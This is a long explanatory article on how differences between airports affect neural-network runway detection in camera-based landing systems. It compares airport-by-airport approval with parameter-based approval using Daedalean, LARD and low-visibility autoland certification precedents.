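# How differences between airports affect learned runway and terrain perception

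## How a camera-based landing system works, and why the airport matters

A camera-based landing system finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft and uses them to work out where the aircraft is, as pilots do by eye on a clear day. The camera needs no equipment on the ground. Airliners can already land themselves using the instrument landing system (ILS), in which antennas beside the runway transmit radio signals for the aircraft to follow. But this requires Category III, the most demanding grade of ILS equipment, and few airports can justify the cost. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an article from an Airbus research unit, reports that Airbus aircraft use nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have Category III.

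The drawback is that the system depends on what each airport looks like. Current designs find the runway with neural networks, programs that learn from example images instead of following hand-written rules. Airports differ in paint, pavement, lights and scenery, so a network that learned from some of them may do worse at others. Engineers cannot tell which airports will cause trouble by reading the code, because the network's behavior is determined by millions of numbers that mean nothing individually.

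### From picture to position

Daedalean, a company in Zürich, built a system of this kind for small aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spent a year studying it with the company. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system stage by stage. The system works by day, in clear weather, on hard-surface runways, from 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) before the runway. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera that takes six 12-megapixel pictures a second.

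Each picture goes first to a runway detector, a neural network that draws a box around any runway it finds. Ordinary tracking software links the boxes from one picture to the next. It makes a runway available for selection only after several detections, and drops a runway that goes too long without a new one. The pilot then selects the runway for landing, or the flight plan determines it.

The system next enlarges the box to three times its size, cuts out that part of the picture and rescales it to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network, the runway extractor, reduces this crop to six numbers. Two locate the vanishing point, where the runway's long edges would meet in the picture if extended. Three are angles that give the directions of the lines, and the last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. At least six numbers are needed because an aircraft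 has three coordinates of position and three of rotation. Four copies of the extractor, trained from different random starting points, run in parallel, and the system uses their disagreement to help estimate how uncertain the six numbers are.

Balduzzi and colleagues decided against using the four corners of the runway, although corners seem simpler, because trees can hide a corner and because the height estimate depends on the angle between the two long edges, so a small error in one corner causes a large error in height. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) used corners in *LARD*, a public collection of runway images for research, because a person can mark them on any picture, including video from the web, without knowing anything about the camera.

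The remaining steps use no machine learning. The first, pose estimation, uses a fixed formula to calculate the aircraft's pose (its position and attitude relative to the runway) from the six numbers and the runway's width, which comes from an onboard database. A filter then compares each new pose with where a descending aircraft should be at that moment and combines the two, weighting each by its uncertainty. It outputs a smoothed position and, much like an ILS display, the deviation from the planned descent path.

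The formula and the filter work the same way at every airport, but the two networks and the database do not, so an unfamiliar airport can cause errors in them. The display can help reveal network errors by drawing the extracted edges over the camera picture. If the edges line up with the real runway and the database width is right, the pose is also right, regardless of how the network found the edges.

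Daedalean's landing system has been slow to reach the market. Its US partner Avidyne announced in 2021 that their joint product, PilotEye, would include landing guidance from the start. Instead, PilotEye became a system for detecting other aircraft, and Daedalean's product page lists landing guidance only as a possible expansion. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA reported that PilotEye was still going through certification and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified anywhere in civil aviation. The drone maker Destinus has since bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs (Destinus, 2026). Destinus promises to keep working on civil aviation, though according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025), uncrewed aircraft are now its priority.

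### Why one camera needs a known length

The system needs the database width because a single camera cannot recover distance by itself. An object of width *W* at distance *Z* covers *w* = *fW*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is a property of the lens and sensor. The picture gives *w* and calibration gives *f*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *W* and *Z*. Doubling both does not change *w*, so a sharper camera does not help.

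Two of the runways in Daedalean's Florida flight tests have nearly the same proportions, but one is almost twice the size of the other. Runway 10 at Sebastian measures 975 by 23 meters, and runway 9L at Melbourne measures 1,829 by 46. On a three-degree descent, an aircraft one nautical mile from Sebastian is about 320 feet up, and its camera records nearly the same runway outline as it would two nautical miles from Melbourne at 640 feet. A system that confused the two runways would still get the descent angle right, but its distance and height estimates would be wrong by a factor of two.

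The known width gives the distance, *Z* = *fW*/*w*, so any error in the width produces the same percentage error in the distance. Other known lengths would also work. Daedalean's database holds the width, the slope, the coordinates of both ends and a name for every supported runway, though Balduzzi and colleagues expect that later versions might estimate width and slope in flight.

Acubed's design uses a single network to draw the boxes and estimate the distance directly, without being given the runway's width. On simulated images, the estimate is usually within a few percent. The network must therefore learn scale from the training images, perhaps from the usual size of runways or their markings, and what it learns may not carry over to an airport with unusual dimensions. Acubed expected that supplying runway dimensions would improve performance across airports.

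### The runway as seen on approach

Most paved runways have the same parts in the same order. The threshold, where the part usable for landing starts, is nearest the aircraft and often has a painted line across it. The threshold stripes come next, a row of parallel white bars that Ducoffe and colleagues call the "piano", followed by the runway's number, which gives its compass direction in tens of degrees. A broken centerline runs along the runway. Two broad rectangles, one on each side of the centerline, mark the aiming point about 300 meters beyond the threshold. The edges of the pavement appear to converge toward the far end.

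Many runways lack some of these, and developers differ in what they require. Daedalean's system requires a visible centerline and number, while the main task in LARD includes only runways with threshold stripes that are fully in view in clear daylight.

### Two ways for the data to shift

Developers trust a trained network on new pictures because of a result in statistics. Let *P* be the distribution of pictures the system will receive in service, meaning which kinds occur and how often. If developers train the network on enough pictures drawn independently from *P*, then with high probability its average error in service will be close to its average error in training. The result does not cover pictures drawn from a different distribution. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

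Differences between airports come in two forms that call for different remedies. One is a change in how often each kind of runway turns up. If *p* is the share of landings on each kind and *e* is the network's error rate there, the overall error rate is the sum of *p* times *e* over all the kinds, and this change alters the *p*'s. For example, a hypothetical detector misses the runway in 1% of pictures of broad, freshly painted runways and in 10% of pictures of narrow, faded ones. An operator who makes 90% of landings on the broad kind gets a miss rate of 1.9%, while one who splits landings evenly between the two kinds gets 5.5% with the same network. Anyone who knows the error rate for each kind can calculate this effect in advance.

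A change in what runways look like is harder to deal with. If no training image shows a runway in a desert, there is no error rate for deserts to include in the sum, and someone has to take pictures there or simulate them convincingly. Daedalean's images, from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, lacked desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 meters, and contained too little bad weather. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore say that a dataset should cover every condition in which the system will operate. They also set the stricter requirement that those conditions appear in the same proportions as in real service, but left estimating the proportions to a later, production-level analysis.

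### Splitting pictures by airport

To measure how well a network handles new pictures, developers divide their images into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Developers compare candidate versions on the validation set, and because they use it repeatedly, their choices gradually become tailored to its images. They save the test set until the end to get a final, unbiased score.

How developers split their pictures between training and validation determines what the validation score measures. Daedalean's camera records about 540 pictures in a 90-second approach. If a few of those are picked at random for validation, nearly every one will have a close match in the training set, taken a sixth of a second earlier or later, and a network that had merely memorized the runway would pass. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore kept several validation sets. One held random pictures, and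 they expected the score on it to be close to the training score. Others held whole approaches to runways that also appeared in training, to show what to expect where the developer has already collected data. Another held runways entirely absent from training, and errors on it were much larger. The project never labeled a final test set because the system was still in its design phase.

Testing a model on airports that contributed no training images is stricter than testing it on new runways at airports it has already seen, because runways at the same airport share their surroundings and often their maintenance. LARD includes this stricter test. Its training images come from 32 runways at 16 airports, and its simulated test images come from 79 runways at 40 other airports. Ducoffe and colleagues also limited the training set to a few hundred images per runway because they judged that thousands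 would be too similar.

The number of airports thus matters more than the number of pictures. Daedalean's 200,000 labeled photographs cover only a small sample of airports. If one airport in twenty has an unusual feature that causes problems, a random sample of 14 airports will include no airport with that feature about half the time (0.95 to the 14th power is 0.49). With 40 airports, the chance falls to 13%.

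### What an approval covers

Regulators approve equipment and its use separately. An equipment approval certifies that a device, as installed in a given type of aircraft, does its job safely within stated limits. According to AIN (2022), Avidyne applied for one such approval, a supplemental type certificate for PilotEye, in December 2021. An operational approval goes to an airline or other operator and covers its procedures, its crew training and the conditions in which it may use the equipment. An airliner with a certified automatic landing system is still not allowed to land in thick fog unless its operator is authorized for such landings.

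A limit on airports can therefore go in the flight manual, where it binds everyone who flies the aircraft, or in an operator's authorization, where the regulator can add airports for one company at a time. Private pilots flying in clear weather mostly need no operational approval, so for a system like Daedalean's the limit would have to be in the manual.

The requirements for the equipment also depend on how much harm a failure could do. Design assurance levels run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety, and higher levels require more evidence from the developer. Balduzzi and colleagues put landing guidance at level C when it advises a pilot who can look out of the window, and at level A when it steers the aircraft and nobody is there to correct its mistakes.

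Nobody has settled how a neural network could reach level A. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try out one form of safety argument on a hypothetical system that lines the aircraft up with the centerline after touchdown. They warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for AI.

### Three answers

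Three approaches could determine where an aircraft may use a landing system whose networks learned from a limited number of airports. An approved-airport list would allow it only at the airports or runways named in the approval. A parameter-based approval would allow it at every airport whose properties, such as runway width, markings and surface, fall within stated limits. Map-anchored perception would allow it wherever an airport mapping database (a surveyed record of the runways, taxiways and markings) can supply the runway's true position and shape and expose a false detection.

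## The case for approving learned perception airport by airport

An approved-airport list is the most cautious of the three answers, and the first argument for it is precedent. For the hardest landings, regulators require a check that the aircraft and runway work together, even when the aircraft is certified and the runway is well equipped.

### Automatic landing in low visibility

On a Category II approach, pilots may descend to as low as 100 feet before they must see the runway or its lights. On a Category III approach they may go lower, sometimes all the way to touchdown, so the autopilot usually lands the aircraft. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 20-191* sets the airworthiness criteria the aircraft must meet, and its *Procedures for the Evaluation and Approval of Facilities* (2019) covers the separate evaluation of the ground equipment.

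Aircraft and airport requirements do not align exactly. In *Suitability for LVO* (2022), a workshop presentation on low-visibility operations, the airline trade association IATA said that no standards match aircraft certification to airport requirements, that a runway suitable for one aircraft may be unsuitable for another, and that nobody can define a general category of "irregular" runways. *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), similarly says that approving a runway for Category II or III does not guarantee that it meets the needs of every aircraft model.

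The best-known mismatch involves the ground just before the runway. An automatic landing system uses a radio altimeter to time its flare, the raising of the nose that slows the descent before touchdown. The altimeter bounces radio waves off the ground, so it measures height above whatever is below the aircraft, which may not be level with the runway. An airliner on a three-degree path at 140 knots descends about 3.8 meters per second. If it crosses a 6-meter sea wall, the reading drops by 6 meters almost at once, a change that normally takes 1.6 seconds. Depending on the aircraft, this can cause a brief altimeter failure warning, a wrong throttle response or an inconsistent flare.

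In such a case, the equipment is working, but its approval assumed flatter ground. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.113 General* (2022) therefore requires the flight manual to state the runway conditions used for certification, including the slope of the touchdown zone and the ground profile under the approach.

In Europe the airline must then check that each runway suits the operation, and the UK has had the same rule since October 2025. The FAA lists restricted US runways in a table in each airline's operations specifications, the document that sets out what the airline may do. But the airline must also determine, for every runway where it uses automatic landing, that the system lands safely there. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) recommends that operators keep their own lists of eligible or ineligible runways. It also recommends making at least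 one approach in better weather to any runway where the operator knows of no similar aircraft already making Category II or III landings.

### How a difficult runway gets accepted

Suppose an airline wants to make Category III automatic landings on runway 29 at Asturias, on Spain's northern coast. EASA uses this runway as an example because a 2007 chart shows the ground dropping by more than 6 meters about 300 meters before the threshold.

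The airline first looks for records of earlier landings. Records from its own flights, the manufacturer, the Spanish authorities or another airline can be enough if they cover the same runway and generally the same aircraft model. They no longer count if the runway or its surroundings have changed in a relevant way.

If there are no such records, the airline compares the limits in the flight manual with published data on the runway. The main source for the terrain is a special chart with contours at one-meter intervals and a ground profile reaching 900 meters from the threshold. If the runway fits within the aircraft's limits, the airline can accept it without a test flight.

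Asturias, with its drop, would probably not pass on paper. The airline then has to fly there, and EASA suggests scaling the number of landings to the terrain:

| Terrain grade | Last 60 m before the threshold | From 60 m to 300 m out | Minimum landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Within about 1 m of threshold height | Within about 1 m of threshold height | Usually none |
| Moderate | Within about 1 m | Rise under 7%, or a step under 3 m | 1 |
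| Complex | Within about 2 m | Rise up to 15%, or a step up to 6 m | 3 |
| Very complex | Beyond the limits for "complex" | Beyond the limits for "complex" | 4 to 6, then at least 15 more |

The first 600 meters of the runway get a similar grade for slope, and the worse of the two grades decides the program.

Asturias is very complex because it has a step of more than 6 meters. The airline makes the first four to six landings without commercial passengers, in weather good enough for an ordinary Category I approach. If nothing goes wrong, it makes at least 15 more with different weights, winds or flap settings, working up toward the maximum landing weight.

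A recorder samples flight data more than once a second from 300 feet until the nose comes down after touchdown. It records radio and barometric altitude, vertical speed, pitch, throttle position and elevator commands. The airline and the authority review the data together to see where the flare began, where and how hard the aircraft touched down, and whether the flare had any flaw that might lead a pilot to think the system had failed and disconnect it.

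Asturias may avoid most of this because it has an artificial radio altimeter surface, a structure that gives the altimeter a more suitable surface to measure from. EASA says such a structure may lower the grade to moderate, which requires only one landing.

The American procedure depends more on where the aircraft type has already landed. The first time a type uses any irregular runway, the FAA expects four to six successful landings outside passenger service, with recorded data and a qualified observer, and then typically 15 or more in normal service. If the type later goes to a different irregular runway, the FAA expects the same number of landings again, though usually without the recordings. The FAA gives the example of a Boeing 767 that is approved at Seattle and now needs approval for runway 10L at Pittsburgh. A second airline bringing the same type to the same runway needs only 15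 successful landings in normal service.

The Pittsburgh example is the most useful one for advocates of a list of approved airports. Even when an instrument is well understood, success at one difficult runway is not normally enough to approve it at the next, although the FAA can give some credit for performance at similar places.

### Approaches and airports that need special permission

Required navigation performance (RNP) approaches use onboard navigation to keep the aircraft within a stated distance of a planned path, which may curve between mountains. The most demanding ones are labeled "authorization required" (AR). A mistake in programming or flying one of these could take the aircraft into terrain, so the FAA's authorization depends on the software version and on approved training for the pilots and the dispatchers who release the flight, as well as on an approved navigation unit.

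Until recently the FAA also listed the foreign approaches that an airline could use. Its *Removal of All Foreign Procedures and Foreign Airports* (2025) ended that list and the lists of foreign runways for Category II and III. The FAA said international standards had made its own review "redundant and unnecessary". Airlines still have to assess the risks of foreign procedures themselves, and the table of restricted US runways remains.

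The history of Category III landings suggests that approved-airport lists make sense in a technology's early years, rather than as a permanent requirement. When these landings were new, the FAA's *Procedures for the Approval of Facilities* listed the US and foreign facilities where airlines could make them. The FAA dropped the foreign lists only after countries had standardized what the aircraft depends on. Landing cameras have not reached that point. International standards cover paint and lights, but no standard governs the fields, roads and roofs around a runway, which also appear in the camera's image.

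Pilot qualification rules may be the closest precedent for approving learned perception airport by airport. A US regulation, 14 CFR 121.445, lets the FAA designate special airports because of features such as surrounding terrain, obstructions or complex procedures. Before flying to one, an airline captain must have studied approved pictures of it within the past 12 months, or one of the two pilots must have flown in and out during that time. The requirement does not apply when the cloud is high enough and visibility is at least three miles. A pilot's license and aircraft qualification certify general skill, but not knowledge of what a particular valley looks like from the air.

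European airlines sort airports into categories A, B and C. Captains need no special preparation for an ordinary category A airport. They need a briefing for category B, and for category C they also need a visit as an observer or a session in a suitable simulator. Innsbruck, in an Alpine valley, is a common example of category C.

Both systems single out difficult airports and leave the rest open to any qualified crew. An approved-airport list would close every airport to a network until someone had checked that airport. The reason for the stricter rule is that regulators have a century of experience with what confuses pilots and can usually identify a difficult airport in advance, but they have little comparable experience with runway detectors.

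### Why a good average can hide a bad airport

The precedents show that approval by place is workable. The main argument for applying it to learned perception concerns how failures are distributed.

Suppose a system is used at 500 runways with equal traffic. At 499 of them, it gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 100,000. At the remaining runway, something in the scene misleads the network on one approach in 20. The average failure rate is about one in 9,000, but passengers bound for that runway face about 450 times that risk. With two approaches a day using the system, the error would occur there about every ten days. Excluding that runway would cut the overall failure rate by about 90%.

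Some of the usual protections are also less effective when a failure is tied to a place. If errors occurred at random on one approach in 20, two approaches in a row would both go wrong only once in 400 times, and a crew that broke off the landing could reasonably try again. But if something in the scene causes the error, the second approach will probably go wrong too. Extra copies of the network may not help either. If Daedalean's four extractors were all trained on the same images, they could all make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

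After an accident at an airport where the system had repeatedly failed, the public is unlikely to accept its average performance across airports as a defense. An engineer would not accept it either, since a few approaches there before approval could have exposed the problem. The case for approving each airport separately holds even if the system performs poorly at only a few airports, because the average does not show which ones they are.

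### Where the comparison with terrain breaks down

Engineers understand how a radio altimeter interacts with the ground, so they can predict from a chart which runways will cause trouble. EASA can write limits in meters because height is what matters. Engineers also know which conditions to vary in the test landings, and a structure on the ground may fix the problem. But when a runway detector fails at an airport, engineers may not be able to identify the cause. The same network might work again after the light changes, and nobody would know whether shadows, wet pavement or a nearby road had caused the failure.

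This affects how much a test landing proves. The ground at Asturias is much the same shape on every approach, so a serious problem with the altimeter should show up within a few landings, but a camera's view changes by the hour. If the network fails on one approach in 20 at an airport, 20 test landings still have a 36% chance of all succeeding (0.95 to the 20th power). Twenty successes in a row only rule out failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Even that assumes the landings are a fair sample of conditions at the airport, and 20 landings in one sunny week would not be.

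Changing conditions at an airport are a further difficulty. Under EASA's rules, old landing records lose their value after relevant changes to features such as the terrain before the threshold, the runway's dimensions or its visual aids. New paint might count as a change to the visual aids, but snow, a low winter sun or a newly plowed field would not, though any of them could affect a network's output. An approval based on summer flights might therefore be unreliable by January, even if the airport has made no changes.

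The current rules also rely on airlines and pilots to make checks that they could not make for a neural network. The FAA evaluates suitability for automatic landing only at runways with Category II or III procedures. Elsewhere, in *Potential Flight Hazards*, the FAA expects pilots to consider the runway's slope, the terrain before it and the height at which the approach crosses the threshold, all of which they can look up. No chart shows whether a particular network will recognize the runway, so the developer or the regulator would have to test the network and publish a list of the runways where it works.

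One existing check addresses a problem similar to the camera problem. Enhanced flight vision systems show pilots a sensor image of the scene ahead, often in infrared. EASA tells operators to check that the lights at each airport are of a kind their equipment can display. Here too, however, the cause is known, and an operator can do the check by finding out which lamps the airport uses.

These differences weaken the case for copying the terrain procedure, but not the case for testing at each airport. If nobody knows which features of an airport cause failures, measuring the airport will not reliably predict them, so trying the system there becomes more valuable. But the comparison cannot justify approving an airport after a handful of flights and keeping that approval valid until someone moves the runway threshold. A list of airports approved for learned perception would need to limit each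 entry by season and time of day, with expiry dates or regular rechecks. It would also need data from far more approaches, many of which developers could collect with little added risk by running the system in the background while pilots land the aircraft.

### The airports nobody planned to use

The main objection is that the list of approved airports would grow slowly. Twenty landings on one runway at each of the nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus aircraft use would come to almost 80,000 landings. Other runways, other aircraft types and new versions of the network would add to that number, and collecting and labeling images would be a separate cost. If the list were as short as the list of airports with Category III equipment, a camera system would do little for the airports without that equipment, which it was meant to serve.

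The shortage of evidence would be worst at diversion airports, where aircraft go when they cannot reach or use their destination. Airlines know some of these in advance, such as the named alternates for a long flight over water, and could have them tested and put on the list. But a fire or a medical emergency may send an aircraft to a runway that its operator has never used. Few aircraft with the system would have landed there, so records from normal service would be scarce. Yet a crew might need help most at such an airport, which may be a small field with no ILS.

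Defenders of an approved-airport list can argue that it is meant for routine flights. In an emergency, US rules already let a pilot deviate from them as far as the emergency requires, and a system that nobody has tested at an airport may still be better than the alternatives. If flying on to a listed airport carried a one in ten chance of disaster, a crew would be right to accept a one in fifty chance of failure at a closer, unlisted one. The approval could allow crews to use the system at unlisted airports in an emergency, with a warning on the display.

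That answer depends on a pilot who can read the warning and look out of the window. Automatic landing for small aircraft is partly meant for when the only pilot has collapsed. The software would then have to choose between a listed runway 50 minutes away and an unlisted one 10 minutes away. To choose well, it would need an estimate of how likely the network is to fail at the unlisted runway, and a list of approved airports does not provide one.

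## The case for approving any airport that meets stated parameters

Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for a single-engine turboprop, takes over when a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport from its database based on runway length, distance, weather, terrain and remaining fuel, then flies there by satellite navigation and lands. A runway qualifies by meeting these criteria, even though nobody has tried Autoland at every airport it might choose.

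Pilots already use a calculation to decide whether a runway is long enough. The flight manual gives the landing distance for each weight, wind and elevation, and the pilot compares it with the runway's published length. No authority keeps a list of the runways that are long enough for each aircraft, because the calculation works everywhere. A parameter-based approval would apply the same idea to landing by camera.

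Standards also determine much of what the camera records. Ducoffe and colleagues point out that runway markings follow a standard, and under international rules the number of threshold stripes depends on the runway's width (a 45-meter runway has twelve). If a network has learned to find such runways at enough airports, it should find the next one too, and testing it at each of nearly 4,000 airports would mostly repeat the same result. Under a parameter-based approval, a new runway would qualify once its data fell within the stated limits. If an airport fell outside a limit, its operator would know which one and could sometimes correct the problem by repainting the markings.

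Autoland is a weaker precedent than it seems, however. It gets its position from satellites and its height near the ground from a radio altimeter, so it works the same whether the runway lies in a forest or a desert. Its criteria also bear directly on the landing, since an aircraft that needs 1,200 meters will run off the end of an 800-meter runway. And it considers only runways with a published satellite approach that includes vertical guidance, so specialists have already surveyed the obstacles and designed a safe path to each one. The criteria therefore select from a worldwide list that other people maintain. For a camera system, the criteria would have to predict whether a network will recognize the runway, which is a less direct relationship.

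### Two definitions of a suitable runway

Engineers call the stated conditions under which a system should work its operational design domain (ODD), a term borrowed from automated driving. Daedalean wrote one for its landing system, and Ducoffe and colleagues wrote one for LARD. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the LARD ODD because the first version's sampling had produced unrealistic landings. It also added airports with two or more runways because they handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

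| | Daedalean | LARD, first version | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the threshold | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the threshold |
| Descent angle | 2.5° to 8° | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Angle to either side of the centerline | Under 5° | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Nose left or right of the runway's direction | Under 30° | Up to 10° | Up to 24°, or 18.5° close in |
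| Bank | Under 30° | Up to 10° | Up to 30°, or 10° close in |
| Light and weather | Sun more than 5° above the horizon, visibility at least 4 km | Clear daylight | Clear daylight |
| Runway | Active, hard surface, fairly maintained, centerline and number visible, in the database | Threshold stripes, fully in view, one candidate runway | Threshold stripes, several candidates allowed |

The position limits in LARD form a cone that widens with distance from the runway. In the first version, the cone extends from 213 to 369 meters above the runway and 389 meters to either side of the centerline at three nautical miles out. A pilot can check limits like these without visiting the airport. For example, London City has an unusually steep descent of 5.5 degrees. That angle is within Daedalean's definition but outside both LARD definitions.

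Nearly all the numbers, though, describe the aircraft's position or the light. The row for the runway contains only words, such as "fairly maintained", with no measurement attached. None of the three definitions limits the runway's width or covers the surrounding land. Daedalean's sets no requirement for the color of the markings except that they contrast with the surface. Requiring a runway to be in the database does make the approval a kind of list, but anyone can add runways to it from survey data without testing the network on them.

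Some of the limits reflect what the developers could simulate. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, explain that they restricted LARD to clear daylight because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They limited the task to one candidate runway because a detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. Limiting an approval to what developers could test is sensible, but it may exclude conditions the network could handle well.

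### Turning limits into requirements for data

A limit such as "visibility of at least 4 km" is hard to check against a set of images, so engineers translate it into something a computer can measure. Balduzzi and colleagues give sample requirements under which Daedalean's extractor must work on any image with a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95 and a sharpness above 4.5. The requirements also specify the range of distances and angles, so the people collecting data know which images they need.

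Cappi and colleagues set four requirements for LARD. The images must come from a suitable source, cover the whole ODD, match the expected distribution of each parameter and carry accurate labels. When they checked the dataset, they examined aircraft position much more thoroughly than the differences between airports. The aircraft positions in the training set spanned the whole cone, but only a few images showed the runway large and close, which could bias the training. For the airports, they had a world map of the locations and a description of the variety in surfaces and landscapes. They left for later whether the synthetic images are close enough to real ones.

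Even position can fall outside the stated limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only 7,868 of 12,212 LARD training images, about 64%, lay inside the cone. One possible reason is that Ducoffe and colleagues generated the approaches by adding random noise to the middle of each range, which could push some values out of range. If each of the six parameters stayed in its range 93% of the time, independently of the others, all six would do so in only about 65% of the images.

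European guidance requires this kind of check but doesn't specify a method. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center write that EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". These requirements match the two that Balduzzi and colleagues set for a dataset, full coverage and realistic proportions. Stefani and colleagues say that how to demonstrate completeness is still undetermined. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) likewise finds no comprehensive process that meets both requirements.

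EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, opening them for comment in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not a system that lands the aircraft with nobody able to step in.

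The American counterpart of the ODD is the set of "foreseeable operating conditions", which includes all known normal and abnormal conditions. In a July 2026 GE study for the FAA, Paul and colleagues believe that customers, engineers and regulators must agree on these conditions, at different levels of detail. They also require the training data for their hypothetical runway alignment system to include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the network's output.

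Their example network shows the value and limits of naming a condition. Its images come from a flight simulator, in which a Cessna moves along runway 04 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. A version trained only on afternoon images had an error score of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. Another version, trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images, scored 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night. The night error fell by more than three quarters once somebody had named night as a condition and supplied images of it. But all 179,327 training images for the second version show the same simulated runway, so the scores don't measure how either version would do at another airport.

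### Counting the cells

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much of an ODD the data cover. Some parameters are continuous, such as distance, and others have a fixed set of values, such as season. Divide each of the *m* continuous parameters into *n* equal steps, and let *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₚ be the numbers of values that the others can take. The number of possible combinations, or cells, is

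*N* = *n*ᵐ × *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₚ

and the coverage ratio is the number of cells that contain at least one image, divided by *N*.

For Daedalean's data, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the ratio for position only. Dividing each of three parameters into ten steps gives 1,000 cells, and the training and validation images filled about 700 of them, a ratio of 70%. The empty cells represent situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The researchers suggest filling these cells with simulated images or altered copies of real ones.

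The coverage ratio depends heavily on the size of the steps. With one step per parameter, there is a single cell, and any dataset scores 100%. With twenty, there are 8,000 cells, and the same images would almost certainly score lower. A 95% coverage requirement would therefore be very weak unless the regulator also fixed the step size.

The choice of parameters also matters, and the 70% figure includes none that describe the airport. Suppose there are five kinds of background, four seasons, two runway types (with and without precision approach markings), and a parallel runway either in view or not. That gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations, or 80,000 cells when combined with the 1,000 position cells.

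Daedalean's 200,000 photographs come in sequences, so they fill far fewer cells than they would if they were spread evenly, with two or three in each cell. At 540 photographs per approach, they amount to about 370 approaches, and the background, season and runway stay the same throughout each one. A steady approach passes through ten distance steps while its two angles hardly change, so it fills about ten cells. At that rate, 370 approaches would fill at most 3,700 of the 80,000 cells, or less than 5%. Filling them all would take at least 8,000 steady approaches, and more if runway width were also divided into steps.

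Some combinations can be left out because they cannot occur or do not matter. Stefani and colleagues do this for a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. They begin with 192,000 cells, defined by height difference, vertical speed and the time left before the aircraft pass each other. An aircraft changing height at 3,200 feet per minute covers only 267 feet in five seconds, so two aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height with five seconds left will not collide. Removing such cells, and those in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, leaves 76,416. The 1.97 million rows of data from existing simulations covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%.

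Physics is less useful for airports. Balduzzi and colleagues found no images of very long, narrow runways and excused the gap because few such runways exist. They also excused the lack of images with the sun more than 70 degrees above the horizon, since its effect on the camera should hardly change beyond that. Both judgments seem reasonable, but neither is proven, and people still land on rare runways. Stefani and colleagues' method also does not apply to parameters that are categories with no natural order, such as the type of landscape around a runway.

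Balduzzi and colleagues did not excuse the lack of deserts and of runways wider than 50 meters in their training data. Munich's two main runways are 60 meters wide, hard-surfaced and well marked, so they fit Daedalean's stated limits on a clear day even though no training photograph showed a runway that wide. An approval could set a maximum width of 50 meters and exclude deserts until the developer had collected more data. The parameter method works as it should in this case, because the developer found the weakness on a chart and could set a limit to address it before anyone flew to Munich.

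### Features that nobody named

Stated parameters cover only the features somebody thought to include. A network learns whatever helps it reproduce the labels on its training images, which may include features no engineer listed. An airport could therefore meet every stated parameter and still lack something the network depends on.

Tire marks are a good example. Landing aircraft leave dark rubber near the aiming point, and Cappi and colleagues identify these marks as a clue that people use, perhaps unconsciously, to find a runway. A network trained on busy airports might come to depend on them. It would then do worse at a quiet airport, or at a busy one where resurfacing has just removed the marks. None of the definitions in the table mentions tire marks, so leaving them out of the data would not leave any cell in the coverage count empty.

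Something of this kind may explain why Daedalean's extractor made larger errors on unfamiliar runways, since Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that it had memorized some aspects of its training runways. The unfamiliar runways were part of the data in the coverage analysis, so none was in a desert or wider than 50 meters, and those known gaps cannot explain the errors. Some other difference must explain them, and the analysis did not identify it.

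A finer grid would not necessarily help because, as Stefani and colleagues point out, two inputs in neighboring cells can produce very different responses inside a network. A filled cell shows only that the developers had data for those conditions, and the network may still have given the wrong answer there.

Paul and colleagues expect the foreseeable conditions to be "unbounded" in most practical uses, so a network may always receive an ordinary picture unlike those in its training and get it wrong. They rely partly on other equipment to deal with this. Their design has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would catch scattered errors, but not a mistake that all three networks shared.

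### Finding out what the network uses

A better reply to the objection is that engineers can look for the unnamed features. Cappi and colleagues suggest sorting everything in the picture by how much it should matter:

- Primary features define a runway, such as its four-sided shape, its clear edge and its main markings.
- Secondary features can support the decision, such as a control tower, a parallel taxiway or tire marks, but the network must also work without them.
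- Tertiary features should have no influence, such as the color of the vegetation or the presence of mountains, buildings or water.

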